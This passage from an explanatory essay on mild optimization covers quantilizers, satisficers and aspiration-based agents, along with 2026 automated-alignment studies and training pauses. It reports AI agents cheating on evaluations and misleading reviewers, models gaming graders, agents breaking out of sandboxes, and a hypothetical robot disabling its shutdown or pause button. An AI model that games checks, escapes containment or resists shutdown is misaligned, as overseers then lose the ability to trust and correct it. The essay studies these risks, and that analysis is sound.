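For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The human researchers were 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour, compared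 with $150 for a human researcher.

The comparison favored the agents, which tried about 150 methods for each failure and kept the best, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

A smaller experiment came closer to Gillen's plan, which requires one system to help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and raised the early version's score on a simulated audit to 65%. The released model, after all of Anthropic's own alignment training, scored 72%.

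These agents tried to get the highest score they could, and each built on the highest scores so far, so they were not mild optimizers. Choosing the best of 150 methods applies about seven bits of optimization pressure, not counting what the agents learned from one attempt to the next. A mild version might pick at random from the best 15, but the study did not measure how much worse that would be. The study supports the claim that AI can speed up some alignment research, but it provides little evidence about whether a deliberately limited AI can.

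It also gives examples of what happens when agents optimize hard for a proxy. Training against a single safety test did not improve results on others. Of the 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating. Most of these reran the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but some copied the format of the tests or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported method. The models also scored lower on following instructions after all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was within the margin of error, and the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

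All of this concerned failures that someone already knew how to measure. For harder research, where people have to judge the result themselves, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that if agents face pressure to satisfy human reviewers, the mistakes that survive will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A mild research assistant should produce fewer of these, because it searches less hard for answers that reviewers will accept. Limiting its effort would not address two other problems the paper identifies. Agents may make mistakes unlike any that humans make, and agents with the same training may all make the same mistakes.

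The difficulty has also shown up in practice. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an account of three projects at Arcadia Impact, describes runs that each produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, full of jargon. Researchers who read the logs often came away with a wrong impression. In an earlier 2026 study, researchers at Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck was no longer proposing and running experiments but designing good tests. *Can we safely automate alignment research* offers a hopeful reply, that agents good at measurable research can work on the methods people use to evaluate AI output, which may make the harder research possible to check.

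The stopgap plan depends on how much alignment research speeds up relative to everything else. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* cites a November finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. If alignment research gains less than that, automation shortens the time available. Chen and colleagues expect something like this. They could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour, but more serious failures may appear only when agents work for days, which would make every experiment slow, while feedback on capability is easier to get.

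### Stopping to repair the safeguards

In 2026, developers also gained time more crudely, by pausing training runs. Unlike a mild optimizer, which keeps working under a limit, a paused run does nothing until someone restarts it. The pauses are useful evidence of how long a company will pause and how it uses the time.

Anthropic intervened three times in its *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had begun tailoring its work to its graders, and went back to an earlier copy. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. During that time it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for faults, including some that a model could cheat on, and returned them to use only after repairs. After the summer's incidents it stopped its higher-risk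 training tasks for several weeks, along with outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. By 31 August both sets of tests and most of the training had resumed, with new software to detect and block escape attempts, but some high-risk tasks were still waiting for review.

OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

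The company paused training again later that month, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the pause at 11 days.

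In the most recent pause, which did not follow an incident, Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help develop later ones. UNN reports that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and that he would extend the training delay if progress on safety was unsatisfactory in January.

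These pauses lasted between 11 days and several weeks, long enough to repair containment, build monitors and remove faulty training tasks. Removing those tasks improved the proxy itself. None of the pauses was long enough to solve alignment permanently, unless somebody was already very close. Christiano had predicted that people would not feel able to step back for long, because they would not trust others to give them time, and Amodei's remark about the race describes the same pressure. A limited system that kept doing useful work might be easier to sustain than a complete stop, since its owners would lose less by waiting.

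### Deciding when to loosen

Demski and Garrabrant described the temptation to keep turning up the setting, and the same concern came up in the comments on Gillen's post. Gillen agreed that it was a problem but hoped that a limit derived from a theory would be less tempting to change than one picked by hand. The problem is worse with several developers, because the first to set the limit too loosely could cause a disaster for everyone.

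The tests that companies used in 2026 were mostly good at detecting failures the companies had already seen. OpenAI based one on the Hugging Face incident, placing decoy targets around cybersecurity exercises that were very hard or impossible. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after the decoys in 56% of trials with its safeguards off, and the new model, Astra, never did. The September escape happened later the same month, through a configuration error. Anthropic admits that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a faulty exercise with no permitted solution.

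Unlike these tests, a quantilizer limits how much worse things can get at the next setting, because each extra bit of optimization pressure at most doubles the probability of any action. If testers run a system 30,000 times without a serious failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 10,000, and that it will stay below one in 5,000 after one more bit. If they jump ahead by ten bits, the same evidence rules out only failure rates above about 10%. A cautious developer would loosen the limit one bit at a time and repeat the tests after each step. This works only if the trials resemble real use and the testers recognize failures. Gradual drift would pass every test, since no single trial would contain a failure.

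## Whether a limited system stays limited

Loosening a limit one bit at a time is sound only while the system works under the limit its developers set. A capable system could escape the limit without breaking it, either by rewriting how it makes choices or by building a second system with no limit to do the work.

Whether a limited system is likely to stay limited depends on how its present way of deciding ranks the alternatives. An agent is *reflectively consistent* if it approves of its own way of deciding. It is *reflectively stable* only if it also prefers that way of deciding to every other it could adopt or build. Similarly, a patient who is satisfied with her doctor may still move to an equally satisfactory one across the road, but she will stay if she thinks her doctor is better than any other.

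### Why a satisficer accepts a maximizer

A satisficer is consistent but not stable. Suppose one accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of getting a car painted pink. It could paint the car itself, with a 0.97 chance of success; build a second satisficer with the same threshold to do it, with a 0.96 chance; or build a maximizer to do it, with a 0.99999999 chance. All three plans pass, and the rule gives no reason to choose one over another.

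In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argues that putting a maximizer in charge will nearly always be among the plans that meet a satisficer's threshold. If the satisficer has a strategy that meets the threshold, a maximizer with the same goal, knowledge and means could follow it too, and would switch only to one with a higher expected score. Putting the maximizer in charge therefore does at least as well, unless other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers. If the original strategy is complicated and building a maximizer is easy, a satisficer that takes the first adequate plan may well find the maximizer plan first. One commenter adds that the maximizer may keep working, unsupervised, after the satisficer has what it wanted.

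Another commenter, BruceyB, found a case where a satisficer has to change. Sally, who is satisfied with an expected nine paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below her threshold. A maximizer would refuse the nine and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so becoming a maximizer is the only plan that meets her threshold.

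If Sally can apply her threshold to whole strategies, she has an alternative to rewriting herself. Before the toss, she could commit to refusing the nine, which also gives an expected value of nine, though in this case she would behave exactly as a maximizer does.

A satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change, as several commenters pointed out, so "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong for cases unlike Sally's. But a system that has just received a task is usually below its threshold and has to act, and building a maximizer is one way to reach the threshold. Safety requires the satisficer to reject that plan, but a satisficer is indifferent between it and any other plan that is good enough.

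Limiting the agent's effort instead of its score has the same problem. A clever but lazy person might build an AI to do the work because that takes less effort, and a limit on the person's own effort would allow it. The limit would have to count the optimization done by everything the agent creates, and it is hard to say what that includes, since even a thermostat pushes a room towards a target. Within the agent, a step that takes the top item on a list is also as easy to write as one that takes a random good item. Armstrong thought that only an exceedingly well-programmed ban would keep a satisficer from using some variant of the trick.

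### What restrains a quantilizer

A quantilizer is arguably more stable than a satisficer because it doesn't simply take the first adequate plan it finds. It behaves as though any outcome that is improbable under ordinary behaviour might be arbitrarily bad. It therefore avoids steering hard towards one narrow outcome, which is what a maximizer acting on its behalf would do.

Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a quantilizer would stay limited. They write that it has "no special reason to preserve the quantilization algorithm" when it improves itself or builds new agents. Gillen also thinks that quantilizers are not always stable. His best guess in 2023 was to add Turner's impact measure to penalize any plan that gains much more power than people would expect a quantilizer to gain.

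The cost bound settles a good deal of this. Give every plan that builds a maximizer a cost of 1 and every other plan a cost of 0. If people doing the same job would build a maximizer one time in a million, a quantilizer with *q* at 1/100 will do so at most one time in 10,000. The limit weakens as the plan becomes more common in the base distribution:

| Share of the base distribution that builds a maximizer | Highest chance with *q* at 1/100 | Highest chance with *q* at 1/10 |
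|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 5% | no limit | 50% |

A quantilizer is much less likely than a satisficer to build a maximizer, provided that people rarely build one. Demski and Garrabrant are still right that it has no reason to remain a quantilizer, because nothing in its rule ranks quantilizing above maximizing. If building a maximizer scores best on the proxy, the quantilizer gives that plan as much probability as *q* allows. The protection comes only from the plan's rarity, and a single failure ends it, because the quantilizer's safety bound does not apply to anything the maximizer does afterwards. The chance of building a maximizer also adds up over repeated decisions.

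A quantilizer could escape its limit by modifying itself or by creating a successor agent, and these two routes are also not equally rare. In the comments on a later proof about quantilizers, one reader pointed out that a record of human behaviour contains nothing like "modify yourself to stop quantilizing", because people are not quantilizers. The record may well contain "create a successor agent", however.

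### Giving the agent a reason to randomize

Alex Appel, who posts on LessWrong as Diffractor, published the proof in 2023 in *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, with the details in *Infrafunctions Proofs*. A commenter on Gillen's post had already said that Appel's work would show quantilizers can be reflectively stable.

Appel starts by explaining why random choice usually doesn't last. Suppose an agent picks at random between a painting method that scores 0.97 and one that scores 0.99. It averages 0.98, so by its own standard it would do better to always use the method that scores 0.99. Appel proves more generally that, with an ordinary scoring rule, a random mixture is the best choice only if every option in it is itself a best choice. A smarter agent would therefore tend to remove its own randomness.

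Appel's solution changes the goal to an *infrafunction*, which is a set of scoring rules. The agent judges each way of choosing by the lowest expected score that any rule in the set would give it. A quantilizer corresponds to the set of all scoring rules that are close to the proxy on average over the base distribution.

Suppose the base distribution contains a hundred equally likely methods, with proxy scores of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00. The agent assumes only that the proxy's errors average at most 0.01 over the hundred methods. The errors therefore total at most 1, all of which might fall on a single method. If the agent always takes the top method, its worst-case value is 0. If it picks at random from all hundred, it averages 0.505 and can lose at most 0.01, so it can count on 0.495. If it picks at random from the best fourteen, it averages 0.935 and can lose at most 0.071, so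 it can count on 0.864. No other way of choosing has a better worst case. This agent is a quantilizer with *q* at 0.14, and by its own standard it would do worse as a maximizer.

Appel also proves that the agent keeps this attitude as it learns. After any series of observations, it can revise its set of scoring rules by a fixed formula, and pursuing the revised goal does at least as well, by the agent's original standard, as switching to any other goal. Awkwardly, the formula requires the agent to know what it would have done if events had gone differently, because a scoring rule that it satisfies well in other situations needs less attention in this one.

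This gives a quantilizer the special reason that Demski and Garrabrant found missing, but only if the assumed limit on the proxy's error holds. One commenter objected that Appel had hidden most of the difficulty in that assumption. Given such a limit, even a plain quantilizer that chooses its whole policy at the start would be stable in the relevant sense. A policy that built a harmful optimizer would have a large proxy error, so it would have to be very rare in the base distribution. The hard part is establishing the limit, because simple base distributions don't separate policies that create optimizers from those that don't. The commenter expected policies that create an optimizer to make up most of the top of the ranking.

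The same commenter thought infrafunctions could help with this. Designers could draw simple, cautious boundaries around familiar situations and let the worst-case score drop whenever a plan crosses one. An agent with this goal could work out for itself that a particular successor was a bad idea, provided it judged the successor's actions as it judged its own, or treated the unfamiliar results as uncertain. A serious drawback is that an agent that judges whole histories in this way has an incentive to stop people from leading the world anywhere unfamiliar. Judging only the agent's own policies mostly avoids the problem, but requires designers to work out the consequences of most policies beforehand.

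### Quantilizers that choose their successors

Appel's agent keeps its goal while it learns. Demski wanted a system that could improve its own standards, because he doubted people would ever write a scoring rule, or a rule for learning one, that they would be happy to see a system optimize. He posted a first version of his proposal in July 2018, and *Recursive Quantilizers II* gives a revised one.

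People begin by supplying a base distribution over question-answering systems and a rough rule for scoring them. A quantilizer then draws two systems independently from among the best. The procedure asks one for a better scoring rule and the other for a safer base distribution, then quantilizes again using their answers. It repeats this until another round adds nothing. No system judges itself, so each has a chance of spotting another's mistakes. In the first round, human feedback rules out any system that behaves in a way people have marked as bad. In later rounds, the systems are supposed to understand better what people meant and take the feedback less literally.

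Demski's main worry about the scheme is that its cost bound weakens with each round, because each round can multiply the chance of a catastrophe by 1/*q*. If that chance starts at one in a million and *q* is 1/100, it could reach one in 10,000 after one round and 1% after two, and after three rounds there is no guarantee left. Milder rounds only delay this. With *q* at 1/2, the guarantee runs out after 20 rounds.

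The scheme could still work if each round made the next one safer. Better scoring rules might give low scores to catastrophes that earlier rounds could avoid only by not optimizing too hard. If the risk were one in 10,000 in the first round and halved each round after that, the total would never exceed one in 5,000. Demski suggests accepting a new system only if it cuts the risk substantially, perhaps by half, and stopping otherwise, though he had not worked out the right figure. The previous system would have to estimate the new one's risk, so one bad estimate could be catastrophic.

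Randomness is another danger. If one round happens to select a system with poor values, that system may supply a poor scoring rule, which selects something worse in the next round, and nothing corrects the process. Demski adds that many sets of values are coherent without being the ones people want. If systems with the wrong values make up more than a fraction *q* of the base distribution, the cost bound gives no protection against them. He considered starting from a system that already works and sampling only small changes to it, but even a small change might leave a system's present values intact while making it favour a later change in them. By this stage he was beginning to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong place to start.

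### When building AI is ordinary work

It would be bizarre for a house painter to do the job by building an AI system, so one in a million seems a reasonable figure for the chance of it. At an AI company, building AI systems is ordinary work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before it released a preview of its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* (2026), Anthropic cautions that AI cannot yet build its own successor without people and may never do so, and that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

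These figures show that writing parts of AI systems has become routine work for an AI. They do not show how often that work produces a new optimizer, since most code in a large company does something more mundane. Suppose AI development makes up 5% of the base distribution for a general office assistant. If those tasks score best on the proxy, a quantilizer with *q* at 1/100 may do only AI development.

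Most AI development is harmless, so designers could apply the bound to harmful successors alone. If one AI project in 1,000 produces a system that maximizes without supervision, such projects make up one in 20,000 tasks in the base distribution, and the quantilizer's chance of choosing one is at most 0.5%. But developers commonly train models to score as high as possible, so the dangerous proportion could be higher. If it is one project in ten, the bound rises to 50%. Designers would have to know this proportion to use the bound, but they may not find out that a system was dangerous until long after they built it.

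The company's records also no longer describe human behaviour. A base distribution learned from code written mostly by Claude will reproduce Claude's habits. If an earlier quantilizer had written the code, any action it made a hundred times more common would be that much more common in the new base distribution, and the next quantilizer could multiply it by a hundred again. Recursive quantilizers compound in the same way, and a company could cause this compounding just by training each system on the last one's work.

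Designers could exclude AI development from a system's options. A system that paints cars would be just as useful without it. But Gillen's assistant is supposed to do alignment research, much of which consists of training and modifying AI systems, so the exclusion would make it much less useful.

### One generation or all of them

Gillen's stopgap can tolerate some instability. If a limited system has a 1% chance of producing an unlimited successor, people take that risk once, and they can reduce it by approving each training run themselves. A commenter on Demski's post argued for this approach because finding a method that holds at every level of ability seemed less and less likely. The commenter preferred methods whose failures people can notice and repair, such as a system that falls back on a safe routine in any situation not on an approved list, which people extend over time. Systems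 made safe in this way could be well beyond human ability and help design the next generation.

Demski was less comfortable with this. Even a system slightly smarter than any person who has ever lived, with somewhat wrong values, could do subtle damage, for instance by influencing the direction of alignment research. He also expected that people would eventually want to automate the repairs, which would bring back the problem of a system improving its own standards.

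A permanent limit of the kind Heitzig wants has to survive each time a new generation of systems replaces the last. With a 1% chance of failure each time, it has only about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred generations. To keep the total risk below 2% forever, designers who start at 1% could halve the chance of failure with each generation, but they would have to do so while the systems become more capable and harder to check.

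If AI systems do most of the development, people cannot do all of that checking themselves, so each system would have to judge a successor whose choices it cannot predict. Demski and Garrabrant describe two ways this can go wrong. An agent that trusts its future self because it trusts its own reasoning ends up with inconsistent beliefs, because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. An agent that trusts its future self without a reason may put off a task forever, because it can always do it later. The proofs that avoid both problems cover only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers, and a satisficer that can trust another satisficer may still build a maximizer.

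Appel's guarantee comes closest of these results to what a permanent limit requires, because it does not weaken with time. But it depends on the proxy's average error staying small, and each generation of systems would have to show again that the error is small in a world changed by earlier generations.

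## Agents designed never to maximize

Jobst Heitzig's SatisfIA project gives agents aspirations instead of objectives to maximize. It aims for a lasting limit that depends less on the quality of the proxy than Appel's guarantee does. In PIK's example, a system managing the climate would have the task of keeping warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP, whereas a conventional design would maximize some complicated function of temperature and GDP.

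### Why Heitzig would ban optimization

Heitzig argues for the ban in his lab's agenda. He expects highly capable AI agents soon and is not sure that people can stop them from becoming powerful. He also believes that a powerful agent optimizing an objective even slightly out of line with human welfare can leave the world in a very bad state, and that nobody can define welfare precisely enough to avoid this. If he is right on all these points, no objective is safe to give to a powerful optimizer, so people have to design agents that don't optimize.

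By "optimize" he means searching for the maximum or minimum of some function, exactly or approximately. An agent may still improve things. He lists six laws for such agents, in the style of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and ranks the ban on optimizing above the ban on causing harm. This order makes sense because an agent that tries to minimize harm is itself an optimizer with an imperfect objective, like the system that went to any length to hide its side effects.

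Heitzig thinks non-optimizing design is not enough, because a powerful agent with bad goals can do great damage without optimizing anything. He adds that no agent, human or artificial, should be able to acquire too much power. He also thinks someone has to screen the tasks agents are given. A system asked for a trillion paperclips should refuse, because filling the order would interfere with what other people want, and for the most powerful systems he suggests that a human jury might have to approve each plan. He expects such a jury to reject almost every maximizing goal and accept mostly goals with a set target, so he wants to know how an agent can pursue a target safely.

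Some readers of the agenda doubted that a non-optimizing agent is a coherent idea, since any agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it were maximizing something. Heitzig replied that any agent can be described this way and that the description is uninformative. Whatever an agent does, it maximizes a score that gives 1 to that behavior and 0 to everything else. He objects to agents that choose what to do by searching for the highest value of a function. One reader asked whether a paperclip maximizer that paused for one second in every hundred would count as a non-optimizer. By Heitzig's definition it would not, because it searches for the highest value the rest of the time.

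Another reader thought that the main danger comes from capable agents whose goals conflict with ours, whether or not they maximize. Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a serious problem, but said that people's goals conflict too, so no system can match everyone's. He had also not seen a formal argument that a non-maximizer would seek power as readily as a maximizer, but nobody has shown that it wouldn't.

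### How an agent hits a target

The project's series of posts, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, starts with the simplest kind of target, an expected total. Suppose a household robot has to bring home five litres of pink paint. It has a model that predicts the results of its actions, and it counts the litres without assuming that more is better.

The robot first works out the range of expected totals that each action leaves open. The corner shop has four one-litre tins, so going there can yield anything from 0 to 4 litres. The trade depot has a minimum order of six litres and the robot can carry ten, so going there can yield 6 to 10. The robot then gives each action its own target, the value in its range closest to five, which is 4 for the corner shop and 6 for the depot. Finally it chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that give the right average. If *p*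 is the chance of going to the depot, then

4(1 − *p*) + 6*p* = 5, so *p* = 1/2.

The robot tosses a fair coin and buys either four litres at the corner shop or six at the depot. It never brings home exactly five, but it averages five over many trips.

Targets also have to change as events unfold. Suppose a third shop is waiting for a delivery that has an even chance of arriving. Without the delivery the robot could buy 0 to 4 litres there, and with it 6 to 12, so the expected range is 3 to 8. The target of five litres is two-fifths of the way up that range, so the robot can go to this shop without tossing a coin. When it learns whether the delivery came, it sets a new target two-fifths of the way up the range it now faces, which is 1.6 litres without the delivery and 8.4 with it. The average is still five. The project proved that this method always hits the target on average, provided that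 the target is achievable at the start, the task is finite and the robot's predictions are correct.

Giving an agent a target for the average outcome doesn't make it safe. An agent asked for pre-industrial temperatures on average could randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The coin toss has a milder version of the problem. The corner shop can supply at most four litres, so a robot that goes there with a target of four behaves from then on exactly like a paint maximizer, and at the depot it behaves like a minimizer. The project suggests calculating the ranges from more moderate behaviour. If the robot counted on only 1 to 3 litres at the corner shop and 7 to 9 at the depot, it would still toss a fair coin, but aim for 3 or 7. It would avoid both extremes but end up further from five each time, and it could no longer accept a target of ten.

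The target can also be a range, or cover several quantities at once. Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues (*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, 2024) give the example of buying ten apples or oranges in any mixture for at most one euro each. Their algorithm keeps the expected totals within the permitted set whenever possible, and its computation grows only in proportion to the number of possible events in the model. The quantities can be probabilities, so people could require at least a 95% chance of one event and at most a 1% chance of another.

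Heitzig would also set the required probability of success well below 100%, so that the agent doesn't go to extremes to ensure it. If the goal is a 95% to 99% chance of a pink car, the agent gains nothing from spare cars or armed guards. Oddly, though, if a careful respray works 99.9% of the time, the agent has to use a less reliable method or leave the car unpainted in about one job in 110 to stay under the 99% ceiling.

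This approach assumes that engineers write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from what the system has learned about the world. The project excludes rules that emerge from training, and therefore any agent that consists of a single large network. AI systems built on language models do not have this separation, so a developer could not adopt the design just by changing a setting. Testing has also been limited. PIK describes a team of about 15 part-time volunteers, and Dima and colleagues' experiments measured how quickly one part of the algorithm runs on small random problems.

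### Using the freedom for safety

A target gives an agent many acceptable ways to behave, while a maximizing goal usually allows only one. The SatisfIA designers want the agent to use that freedom to be safe. The simplest method is to choose at random among the acceptable behaviors. Dima and colleagues consider this a useful safety measure in itself, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

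Heitzig thinks random choice is not enough. Drawing a complete plan at random is impractical for long tasks, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. Unsafe plans may also be common. If a third of the ways to get five litres of paint involve stealing some of it, a robot that picks among them at random will steal a third of the time. Theft is rarer with a quantilizer because it samples from a record of human behaviour, in which theft is rare, rather than from everything the robot could do.

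He would therefore have the agent favour plans that do well on generic safety criteria, which need little knowledge of human values. One is *disordering potential*, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to. A plan that gave the agent control of a power grid would score badly on this even if the agent had no plan to switch anything off. Another is KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and can be used to compare the agent's behaviour with a default learned from people. Others measure how much the total varies, or how much the world has changed by the end of the task.

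Simple criteria can go wrong. In one of the project's examples, an agent must bring home fourteen apples at the end of a week and can pick or eat at most six a day. A criterion meant to keep its targets moderate makes it pick six apples on each of the first two days, two on the third, and none after that. A similar criterion meant to keep its daily harvest moderate makes it pick nothing for four days, two apples on the fifth, and six on each of the last two. Both criteria fail because they evaluate only one step ahead. Disordering potential accounts for later steps, but calculating it requires a model that assigns probabilities to everything that might follow.

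### Whether minimizing harm is maximizing again

An agent that always chose the plan with the lowest disordering potential would still be optimizing, and its search could exploit a flaw in that criterion just as it could exploit one in an impact measure. Heitzig's group recommends against strictly minimizing any safety criterion, or any combination of them, because the designers will probably have forgotten something. They suggest that the agent choose at random, with safer-looking actions more likely but every candidate possible. The designers can set the ratio, for instance by making the safest-looking action 100 times as likely as the least safe-looking one.

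This ratio limits optimization pressure much as a quantilizer's *q* does. If no action is more than 100 times as likely as any other, then none is more than 100 times as likely as it would be under a purely random choice, so the criterion applies at most 6.6 bits per step. Suppose half of the adequate actions are harmful, so that a random choice is harmful half the time. That rate falls to about 1% if the criterion gives the harmless actions the best score and the harmful ones the worst, and rises to about 99% if it does the reverse. Over many steps these factors multiply, as they do for a quantilizer that chooses each step separately.

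SatisfIA agents therefore still optimize mildly, but for safety. This is an improvement, since the task no longer gives the agent a reason to keep optimizing. However, Heitzig's algorithm guarantees that the agent hits its target on average without limiting the harm it does along the way. Taylor's bound does limit how much more harm a quantilizer does than people do, though it doesn't guarantee that the quantilizer completes the task. The SatisfIA project's members also leave open what happens if an agent gets another system to maximize for it, and describe a rule against this as beyond their current scope.

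### Goals that lose value past a point

Designers could instead keep the maximizer and change what it maximizes. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, suggest the score *u* = −|*ω* − *R*|, which is highest when the agent's total reward *R* equals the desired amount *ω*. With *ω* at 5, the robot scores 0 for bringing home five litres and −1 for four or six. An agent that shares a supply with others would have no reason to take more than it needs. Developers could also train one system on many values of *ω* and then choose the value that gives the best behaviour.

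The agent still maximizes *u*, and the effect depends on what the designers apply the formula to. If they apply it to the average total, the coin toss between four litres and six scores 0, the maximum, so the robot has nothing more to gain. If they apply it to each outcome separately, the coin toss scores −1, and any uncertainty about the total lowers the score. A very capable robot would then have a reason to keep recounting the tins and guarding them, like the system that used all its resources to ensure it had exactly 1,000 paperclips.

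Roland Pihlakas, who designs safety tests for AI agents, proposes *homeostatic* goals, modelled on how a body regulates its temperature, water and food. Each quantity has a set point, and both too much and too little are bad. The agent has to keep several quantities near their set points, so going to extremes over one usually upsets another. A robot with a set point for energy use would eventually stop recounting the tins, because counting uses energy. This works only if every kind of excess affects at least one of the regulated quantities.

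### From targets to human power

Heitzig's later paper with Potham, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), proposes an agent that tries to increase people's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals, without guessing which goals they actually have. For each person, the agent estimates the probability of reaching each possible goal, squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can choose with certainty between two outcomes has one bit of power, and someone who can choose among eight has three. Squaring favours reliability, so someone who can only choose between two coin tosses has zero bits. There are four possible outcomes in all, and the sum is 4 × 1/4 = 1, whose logarithm is zero.

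When the agent adds up power across people, it gives the most weight to those who have the least. Nothing it gives to someone with at least as much power can make up for taking away a person's last either-or choice. In a small simulation, a robot shared a grid with a person stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, although it did not know where the person wanted to go.

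The agent maximizes only softly. In the simulation, the robot was 32 times as likely to choose an action with half the expected loss of another, but it could still choose either. Heitzig and Potham keep this randomness partly so that the robot explores, and partly in case their measure misses an important aspect of power that full maximization would drive to a very undesirable level.

Heitzig and Potham also predict some worrying behaviour. Such a robot would generally disable a button that destroys it, unless it thought the person was very unlikely to press it, because a destroyed robot can no longer help. If it thought it was greatly empowering people, it might also disable its pause button. It might give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would leave them less able to reach their goals. They say it is unclear whether these effects are undesirable, because they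 occur only when they increase total human power. But total human power is a proxy, and Heitzig originally argued that a powerful agent's proxy will always leave something out.

A later version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives more of the formula from explicit principles and still maximizes it softly. Neither version fully keeps the 2024 principle. The SatisfIA project assumed that no AI should maximize any function of the state of the world or its history, except possibly functions of the agent's own way of choosing, such as how random its choices are. Human power is a function of the state of the world. The new agent gets less credit for each further gain in human power, but no level of it counts as enough.

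The remaining approach limits how hard the agent pursues its objective and puts a great deal of work into the objective itself. This doesn't show that the ban on maximizing was wrong, but it may show that a ban gives designers too little to work with, because an agent that only hits targets needs other people to choose good targets.

### What a permanent limit would give up

A temporary limit only delays what a less limited system could achieve, while a permanent limit gives it up. Arbital raises a version of this problem for quantilizers. Some very good outcomes, such as a one-in-a-billion cure, are improbable from the status quo. A quantilizer would be unlikely to achieve them because it limits how much more probable any outcome can become, which is also how it avoids improbable disasters.

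Targets don't have this drawback in the same way. If people asked for a cure that works in 95% of patients, the agent would pursue it if its model included any way to succeed, even one people were unlikely to think of. They would miss out only on results better than the target. But the agent would then be doing things no person had done, without a quantilizer's bound on harm, so a more ambitious target may also be more dangerous.

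In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that every delay in settling space forgoes an enormous number of possible lives, but that someone who wants to maximize total welfare should care far more about whether settlement happens at all than about when. By his estimate, reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom was not discussing limits on AI, but his argument can be applied to them. A century of mild optimization would be well worth accepting for even a small reduction in that risk.

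A permanent limit on optimization is harder to justify than a temporary one. Suppose, using invented figures, that unlimited systems carry a 20% risk of permanent catastrophe and limited ones 5%, and that a future with the limit is worth a fraction *f* of one without it. The permanent limit is then better if 0.95*f* is more than 0.80, so it can give up at most about 16% of the value. If better objectives later reduced the risk from unlimited systems to 5% as well, the limit would be worth keeping only if it gave up no value. Bostrom counts the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, so a severe, irreversible limit might qualify as one.

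This reasoning assumes that more welfare is better however much there already is. Someone who thinks a very good future is good enough has little reason to mind the missing fraction. Heitzig would also dispute that the fraction is large.

The loss from a limit with no planned end also depends on whether later generations can repeal it. If they do, the only loss is delay. Heitzig's argument justifies keeping the limit until someone can define welfare precisely enough, which he expects never to happen, but it does not require making the limit impossible to remove. An irremovable limit would stop a reckless developer from lifting it, but it would also bind people who had found a safe objective.

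## Arguments that no objective will be good enough to lift the limit

Heitzig's view that nobody will ever define welfare precisely enough is an unproven judgement. Two recent papers try to argue for it.

### Why every proxy has errors

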